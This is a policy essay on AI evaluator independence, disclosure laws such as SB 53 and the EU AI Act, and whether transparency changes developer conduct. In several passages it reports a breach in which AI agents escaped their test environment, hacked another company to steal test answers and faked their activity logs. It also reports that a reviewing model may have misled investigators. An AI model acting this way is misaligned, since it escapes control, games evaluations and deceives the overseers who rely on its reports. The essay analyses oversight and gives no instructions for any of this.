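The team also depended on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, because it could not have read that much material by hand in six days. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The team caught the model making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Checking some of the findings with another company's model would have reduced this concern, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system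 process confidential data.

### The dispute over embedded evaluation

In September 2026 the leading companies promised outside evaluators much deeper access through embedded evaluation, in which evaluators work in a developer's offices with nearly the same access as employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access. Both companies referred to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

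The terms discussed in private were more restrictive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

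The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an embedded evaluator may see training methods worth a great deal to a competitor, and attackers can target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed no sensitive information was accessed. But both proposed measures would make evaluations worse. Employees may speak less freely with a colleague watching. Few people have the skills for this work, so a ban on working at two companies would leave fewer evaluators able to compare companies.

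Controlling what auditors publish is harder, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. Another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap could lead to arguments and redactions. The missing training details in the Hugging Face report are an example.

An earlier exercise gave companies a good deal of control over what was disclosed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies provided their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they used AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and then wrote a public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

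The autumn talks ended in a compromise. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, says that editorial restrictions remained part of the negotiations until October and that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

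Two of OpenAI's agreements show what the evaluators gained and gave up. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
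|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December | Four months, with a team of six |
| Subject | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | At first, selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
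| What OpenAI may withhold | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publication | No results about internal-only models | Nothing from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | What they asked for, what OpenAI refused and whether this affected their conclusions | What they could not assess, and how redactions or refused confirmations affected their conclusions |

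Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House accord but not Altman's promise, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to start without being forced to.

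The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit in Transluce's agreement. One of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company is to let them examine models that outsiders cannot reach, such as the main model in the Hugging Face breach. Transluce may find a problem in such a model and be unable to tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and may be able to act on them, but outsiders will not know what it was told or whether it responded well.

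Apollo's rule on conversations has some merit, because an employee can be mistaken and a formal confirmation makes the company responsible for the statement. But if an employee describes a failure that left no written record, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined, so readers learn that evidence is missing but not what it was.

Giving the evaluator the right to describe such gaps is better than allowing silent redactions, but the developer still decides what counts as confidential. It would be better for a neutral person with access to the full report to settle disputes about redactions, since neither the company nor the evaluator can judge impartially whether secrecy matters more than the public's need to know.

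### Who can be independent of the developer?

Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Payment is also a concern, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid harsh findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better.

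Refusing payment removes this pressure but not others. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need a developer's fees to survive. Both still need the developer's permission for further access. If an evaluator embarrasses a company, the company may refuse its next request and can invite a friendlier evaluator instead.

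Personal and commercial ties can also weaken independence. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might receive another offer, which makes it a poor choice to judge OpenAI. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but that is a different service from assuring the public that they are safe.

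Brundage and colleagues propose several protections, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, and their organisations would benefit from more demand for audits. This interest is a reason to examine the proposals carefully, but the protections would restrict auditors as well as developers.

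Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute, don't depend on developers for funding. They can keep classified or dangerous information secret and may find it easier to share a warning with other parts of the state. But unless the law gives them a right of access, they too have to ask the company for it. A government may also want to attract AI companies or use their products, which would give it reasons to avoid a public dispute with them. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise and staff, or act quickly enough.

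Industry standards can make the terms of evaluations easier to compare. Transluce will report the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such a standard can show that an agreement is weak, but it cannot make a developer accept a stronger one. It also cannot settle disputes about whether the tests are good enough, a problem Huo (2026) raises in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

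Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These powers would protect the public against careless or compliant auditors. The body would also need some control over who conducts each audit, or at least the power to stop a company from dismissing an auditor over its findings, to protect auditors who criticize a developer.

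## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of large AI models to disclose information. Auditors, by contrast, work inside OpenAI or Anthropic under a voluntary arrangement that the company can decline to renew. Under the disclosure laws, some information goes to the public and some to businesses that build on a model, but government officials can see the most.

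### Which developers the laws cover

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, these are usually models that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer further duties.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations would be a general-purpose model in the EU but would need about 16 times as much computing to reach California's threshold.

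New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also regulates large frontier developers, takes effect at the same time.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has crossed a computing threshold, because few companies publish how much computing power they use. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and to consider whether anyone besides the developer could verify that a definition applies.

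### What the public can read

The main document the AI Act requires developers to publish is a summary of the content used to train the model. They must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, they must name large public datasets and list the most heavily scraped internet domains (the top 10%, for larger companies). This is far more specific than the short description of training data in Anthropic's system card. But developers don't have to list individual works, so a novelist may still be unable to find out whether a model was trained on a particular book.

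The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duty began.

A separate California law required developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 to post documentation about their training data by January 2026. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

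SB 53 requires two kinds of public document:

- **A safety framework.** Large developers must explain how they set risk thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights and manage the risks of using models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days.
- **A transparency report.** Every frontier developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

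SB 53 lets a developer put the transparency report inside a model card or system card. The law makes parts of the 2019 model card template compulsory, including contact details. Many developers on Hugging Face leave these out, but few of them train models large enough for the law to apply. The law doesn't require error rates for different groups, which were central to the original template.

Developers must publish the transparency report only when they make a model available to others. A company can use a more capable model internally for months without publishing a report, as OpenAI could with the main model in the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five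 years.

The rule on modified frameworks still leaves room for unannounced changes, partly because SB 53 does not define a "material modification", as Zhu notes.

### What companies that build on a model receive

SB 53 entitles business customers only to the information that developers must give the public. The AI Act requires developers to provide documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must cover the model's abilities and limits, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers can protect trade secrets, so customers may not receive all of these details.

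The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show they comply with the Act, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers what developers must disclose to customers and regulators, and marks who may receive each item. For example, training compute and energy use are for regulators. Developers that sign this part of the Code also promise to answer customers' requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

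These rules would help a company like Perplexity, whose Comet agent depends on other developers' models, but a person choosing whether to use Comet has no right to see the documentation. The Act also exempts developers of many open-source models from documenting them for customers and regulators, unless the models pose systemic risk. A company that adapts another developer's model usually takes on the original developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most adapted models on Hugging Face would fall well below that threshold.

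### What governments receive in private

EU regulators can request a general-purpose model's technical documentation, including how the developer trained and tested it. They can therefore obtain the computing totals that Our World in Data wants companies to publish, but the public cannot.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories must send the AI Office their safety framework, each update to it, and a report on the risks of each model. They must publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject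 to both EU and Californian rules.

In California, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers use the state's reporting system to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

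New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois also requires incident reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that New York, Illinois and California define such incidents identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two laws.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach

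Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August 2026 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, changes to or theft of model weights, without authorisation, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
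- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it

Nobody was hurt in the breach and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena considered each part of that category in July and concluded that the breach was "arguably" outside the law. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Outside investigators later reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to establish.

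The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because the law's text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills. Some accounts of the law, including a summary by Goyal and colleagues, suggest a broader exception for any behaviour during an evaluation.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the incident show materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents had escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision, both kinds of conduct that the law lists in its definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires a link to mass casualties or enormous damage, and breaking into one company to steal test answers falls far short of either. Snow's conclusion is therefore a reasonable reading of the law, though OpenAI could also have justified filing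 a report.

Under the law's wording, a company has to decide how dangerous an incident was before it knows whether to report it, but officials need the report partly to make that judgement themselves. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

The private summaries of internal risks might not have filled the gap either. SB 53 requires a developer to send a summary of "any assessment" but sets no minimum standard for assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule gives companies a reason to assess risks less often or less rigorously.

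California may close some of these gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the definition. Their November report recommended wider incident reporting, but the legislature would have to change the law.

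### Legal statements and outside checkers

Some of these laws require a document that developers used to publish voluntarily. Others give someone outside the company a role in checking it. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Duty | Legal effect on the developer's document | Outside checker |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, SB 53 | The developer must follow it and must not make materially false claims about doing so | None required |
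| Transparency report or system card, SB 53 | The developer must include the listed items and must not materially mislead readers about catastrophic risk | None required, but a large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident report, SB 53 | The developer must file it on time | The Office of Emergency Services reviews the report |
| Safety framework and incident reports, RAISE Act | The developer can be fined for violations | No annual independent audit |
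| Annual audit, SB 315 | The developer must undergo an audit from 2028 | An independent auditor |
| Documentation and training-data summary, AI Act | The developer can be fined if they are missing, incomplete or misleading | The AI Office, which can request documents and evaluate models |
| Model risk report, EU Code | Signatories must send it to the AI Office | The AI Office and, with exceptions, independent evaluators |

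SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers a system card only where it could mislead readers about catastrophic risk. The ban applied when Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low" in its September card. It would not apply to an inflated coding score or a false account of the training data, unless the error also misled readers about catastrophic risk. The ban also excludes statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

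The duty to follow the framework could be stronger, because a company can face a penalty for breaking its own promise, but the company writes that promise and can change it. A developer that fears a lawsuit may replace a precise threshold with a general statement about acceptable risk, as xAI did with its limit on lying, and leave the Attorney General with little to enforce.

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but cannot be fined under that clause. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, which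 is much more likely to affect its decisions than a $1 million fine.

SB 53's supporters call its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check the claims. The law does more for disclosure than for checking, since it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company's records. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, similarly argues that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

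Whistleblowers could be an important source of evidence. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report violations or serious dangers to the Attorney General or federal authorities. This protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law covers other employees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

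California nearly required audits as well, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes an earlier version that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. A California Assembly committee analysis said the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois's audits, required by SB 315, start two years earlier than California's would have. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits.

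Two California laws signed in September 2026 create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia also recognise such bodies, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The governor's order requires officials to publish the application criteria for verification organisations by May 2027. Frontier developers do not yet have to hire one. The November recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

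### The federal framework and bills

The federal government has no comparable disclosure law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The administration has not released the framework, and more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish it (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

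Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that companies also lacked clear answers about who would review their models and which models the framework covered. Government testers may well find problems that a company missed. But the public can't see the rules for the tests or the results, so it can't judge whether the testers looked for the right things.

Three proposals in Congress would add disclosure or outside evaluation:

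- **The FRONTIER Act.** The version described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, would require incident reports within 72 hours and create a public registry of large frontier developers. Three of its four triggers for a report require no harm. Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the industry.
- **The MONITOR Act.** Developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials would see evidence about it first.
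- **The SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would make access a legal duty instead of a favour.

None of these bills is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act's reporting triggers would address the main weakness in the state definitions because they would not depend on an injury having occurred.

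### Should reports be confidential or public?

Companies can confidentially give officials details that would be dangerous to publish, such as how an agent escaped a test environment through a flaw that other companies have not fixed. They may also be more candid if a report will not be published. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary disclosure, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Compulsory confidential reports would reduce that disadvantage.

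Confidential reporting helps only if the recipient has the expertise to understand the reports and the power to act on them. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. SB 53 does not give it the same permission for summaries of internal risks, and requires the office to limit access to staff who need to know. These summaries may contain the earliest evidence that a model is dangerous, yet the federal officials best placed to assess a national security risk might never see them.

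Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the law is working. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from California's public records law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, but the report will include only anonymous, combined information. A customer could learn that developers had reported three incidents, but not whether its own supplier was responsible for any of them.

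The Hugging Face case shows the value of publication. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause five days later. Researchers, including employees of rival companies, then publicly asked how strong the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received and whether there had been earlier warnings. A small state office alone would probably not have thought of all these questions. Public accounts also let other companies look for the same weakness in their own systems.

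The risks of publication depend on timing and detail. A full technical account could help attackers on the first day but be harmless a month later, once companies have fixed the flaw. The date of an incident, the developer's name and the general type of failure are much less sensitive. A better law would require a prompt and detailed confidential report, a short public notice soon afterwards, and a fuller public account once the immediate danger had passed. Officials could agree to delay the notice if it would expose an unfixed flaw, but they should have to record the reason and set a date to review the decision.

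## Who can use what is disclosed, and does disclosure change what developers do?

Laws such as SB 53 can require developers to publish reports, but most users of their products will probably never open them. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, found that only 29% of the AI users surveyed knew of system cards, compared with 73% of the people who build AI products.

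### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders and 56 policymakers or policy advisers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 "transparency features" from 1 to 5. Six are features users might see in a product, such as sources for an answer or a statement of how confident the system is. The other seven concern how the developer builds and runs the system, and include training data information, public documentation, independent audits and privacy information. Respondents also reported whether each feature was provided by an AI tool they had used recently or regularly.

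The researchers then calculated a gap for each feature:

Importance = (average rating − 1) / 4 × 100

Gap = importance − percentage of people who said the feature was available

The availability percentages leave out anyone who answered "I don't know". For privacy information, 66% of end-users said it was available, and the gap between importance and availability was 25 points, so its importance was about 91, or an average rating of about 4.6. Builders considered it nearly as important, at about 87, but 80% said it was available, so their gap was only 7 points.

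| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the 13 features | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average availability | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Average gap (the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures) | 35–36 | 17–19 | 22–23 |
| Current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Knew of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

The groups wanted much the same things but differed in what they thought they were getting. Smith and colleagues see this difference as a sign of power, since builders have the most influence over which features exist. For privacy information, they also suggest a simpler explanation, that builders know where to look for it and how to read it. The survey cannot separate the two because it measured what people believed was available and did not check the products.

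The gap also combines two different scales. If everyone rated a feature 4 out of 5 and 75% of people had it, the gap would be zero, even though a quarter of them lacked something they considered important. The figures for audits leave out the 121 respondents, nearly a third of the sample, who did not know whether independent audits were available.

The sample is not representative either. About two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, all spoke English, and the researchers found most of the policymakers through their own contacts. The 49% figure comes from only 56 policymakers, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points even if the sample is otherwise unbiased. The difference between end-users and builders is large enough to take seriously, but the exact shares may not apply to AI users in general.

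### What readers need to make a decision

The same person may want different information for different decisions. Smith and colleagues asked end-users to imagine asking a chatbot a question and to choose the three most useful features. When the question was where the magnetic north pole is, 12% chose a statement of the system's limits, compared with 44% when it was about a headache that had lasted for hours.

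*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) advises companies to decide who will read a report before deciding what to put in it. The paper borrows the idea of material information from financial reporting. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. A benchmark score may be material to a customer but not to an investor, who may care more about which executive is responsible for managing risk. Partnership on AI, which has published draft recommendations of this kind, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.

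The test works only if a report has identifiable main readers. A system card written for everyone has no main readers, so its developer can justify leaving out almost anything. The table shows how much the needs of five readers differ.

| Reader | Decision | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher reproducing a result | Whether a published score is correct | The exact model version, prompts, settings and test questions, and whether the training data contained those questions |
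| Firm choosing a model | Whether the model suits its task | Error rates on similar work, unsuitable uses, how the developer handles customers' data, and notice of changes |
| Investor | Whether to buy or keep shares | Risks to the company's finances, who manages them, and figures comparable across years and companies |
| Regulator | Whether a developer broke a rule | The records behind the public statement |
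| Person harmed | Whether to complain or sue, and whom | Which system was involved, who is responsible for it, and what it did with the person's work or data |

Even a document designed for one kind of reader can leave out information that reader needs. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments (not the research centre GovAI), asks companies that sell AI to governments to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Sixteen FactSheets earned full marks for explaining the product's purpose, but 21 gave no performance results and 22 disclosed almost nothing about training data. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

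The coalition publishes the FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also worried that competitors would read their answers. Some had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Officials still found the FactSheets useful for starting a conversation. A city can ask what "internal testing" involved and refuse to buy until it gets an answer, but a resident who reads the same FactSheet can't withhold a purchase to get one.

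In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched the aims of data disclosure laws with the least information that would achieve them. A statement that the training data include copyrighted books does not tell a novelist whether a developer used their book. To find out, the novelist needs what they call membership access, a way to ask whether a particular document is in the data and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this access. A regulator would need the data itself to check whether the answers were true.

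An auditor with a large random sample of the training data could judge whether the data represent a city's population. The auditor could not judge from that sample whether the model treats residents fairly, because developers can correct a bias during training or introduce a new one.

### Is seeing a system enough to govern it?

Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people who can see how a system works may not understand it, and that those who understand it may not be able to control it, although calls for transparency often assume otherwise. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas", its engineers had complete access to the system but could not tell exactly where the error arose. Even when people understand a practice, they may be unable to change it, because exposure often works by shaming a company, which may tolerate the shame if the practice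 is profitable. A company can also publish so much that readers miss the important part.

Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around it, instead of only inside the software. For example, a hospital's patients may depend as much on whether nurses feel able to overrule a model as on the model's error rate, and they would not learn this from any model card.

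Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people with the knowledge, time and willingness to question it. After the British government published the full workings of its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions, the model's developers noticed that very few people read the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results, apparently because openness made the model seem trustworthy. Nobody measured whether this was true, but the developers' impression suggests that publication can reduce scrutiny.

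Experts, too, may not fully understand a model or question its approach. A developer of another model, Pensim2, reported not knowing how colleagues had derived some of its equations. One outside review of Pensim2 came from an organisation that used the same type of model, and Kemper and Kolkman doubt that such a reviewer would question that approach.

Defenders of disclosure reply that other remedies depend on it. Shen and colleagues call it a necessary first step in protecting personal data, though people also need privacy laws they can use. Winecoff and Bogen describe documentation as a building block for audits and risk management, and warn that a company may find it very hard to reconstruct facts it did not record at the time. Most users also don't need to read a 210-page system card if a few specialists read it and warn others about anything serious.

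This reply is strongest for facts that only the developer knows, such as where its training data came from or how a model behaved inside the company. It is weaker for faults that outsiders can find by testing a product, which they can do without any disclosure from the developer.

The reply also assumes that somebody will take the later steps. Advocates often compare AI documentation to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues point out that the US government has enforced nutrition labeling poorly. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that the labels on 48% of products were wrong about vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped checking labels by random sampling.

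### Did companies improve after researchers named them?

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested whether public criticism changes products. It followed up Gender Shades, an audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in May 2017, sent the companies the results that December, and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

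All three companies released new versions within about 190 days of receiving the results. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. In that test, every company's system did worst on darker-skinned women. In the table, "gap" means the difference between a system's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
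|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

In 2018 the two unnamed companies had error rates like those of the named companies a year earlier. We would expect this if naming companies had made them improve, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when announcing their updates.

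But this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Without those figures, we can't compare changes in the two groups, as the download experiment with model cards did. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the companies at random. They picked Amazon because police used its technology, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos had felt some of the pressure too. With only five companies, other differences between them could explain the result.

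The follow-up also shows why outside tests matter. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17%. Someone who read only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was almost solved.

Companies may also fix only what auditors measure. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's differences between groups were smallest on gender classification, the task on which both had been publicly audited before releasing updates. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on other tasks. When the programs judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program.

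Sometimes a company drops a system instead of improving it. Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. After outside researchers and Twitter's own staff found that it favoured white faces, the company stopped using it for most previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Outsiders measured the faults in these older cases, but a more recent change began with a developer's own document. After an outcry over Claude Fable 5's system card, Anthropic promised to stop hiding the model's restriction on helping to build language models. Users could hardly have discovered the practice themselves, so the system card probably made the change possible. The disclosure worked because readers understood the problem at once and Anthropic could fix it quickly.

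A company can also respond to criticism by weakening its promise. Because xAI had set a numerical limit on lying, the Midas Project could point out that one of xAI's models had exceeded it. xAI later removed the number. Outsiders cannot tell whether the criticism led to the removal, but critics no longer have a number to compare with xAI's results.

Lawmakers could use public accounts of the Hugging Face breach to test SB 53 against a real case. So far the case has changed only the debate about the law, but officials have since recommended wider incident reporting, which might eventually change what developers do.

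Scoring has had a clearer effect on disclosure than on other conduct. Wan and colleagues argue that the results for AI21 Labs, Writer and especially IBM show that an index can improve companies' incentives. These companies improved their reporting, but nobody has shown that the index also led them to build safer models.

Shen and colleagues write that verifiable information about training data can also support legal claims over copyright, privacy or discrimination, which gives developers a reason to withhold it. California's training-data law names no agency to enforce it, and they expect the state to rely on its unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that had trained on pirated books might prefer that risk to giving copyright holders evidence, unless the penalties would cost more than the lawsuits that disclosure might bring. Shen and colleagues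 therefore want legislators to put one agency in charge, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the violation.
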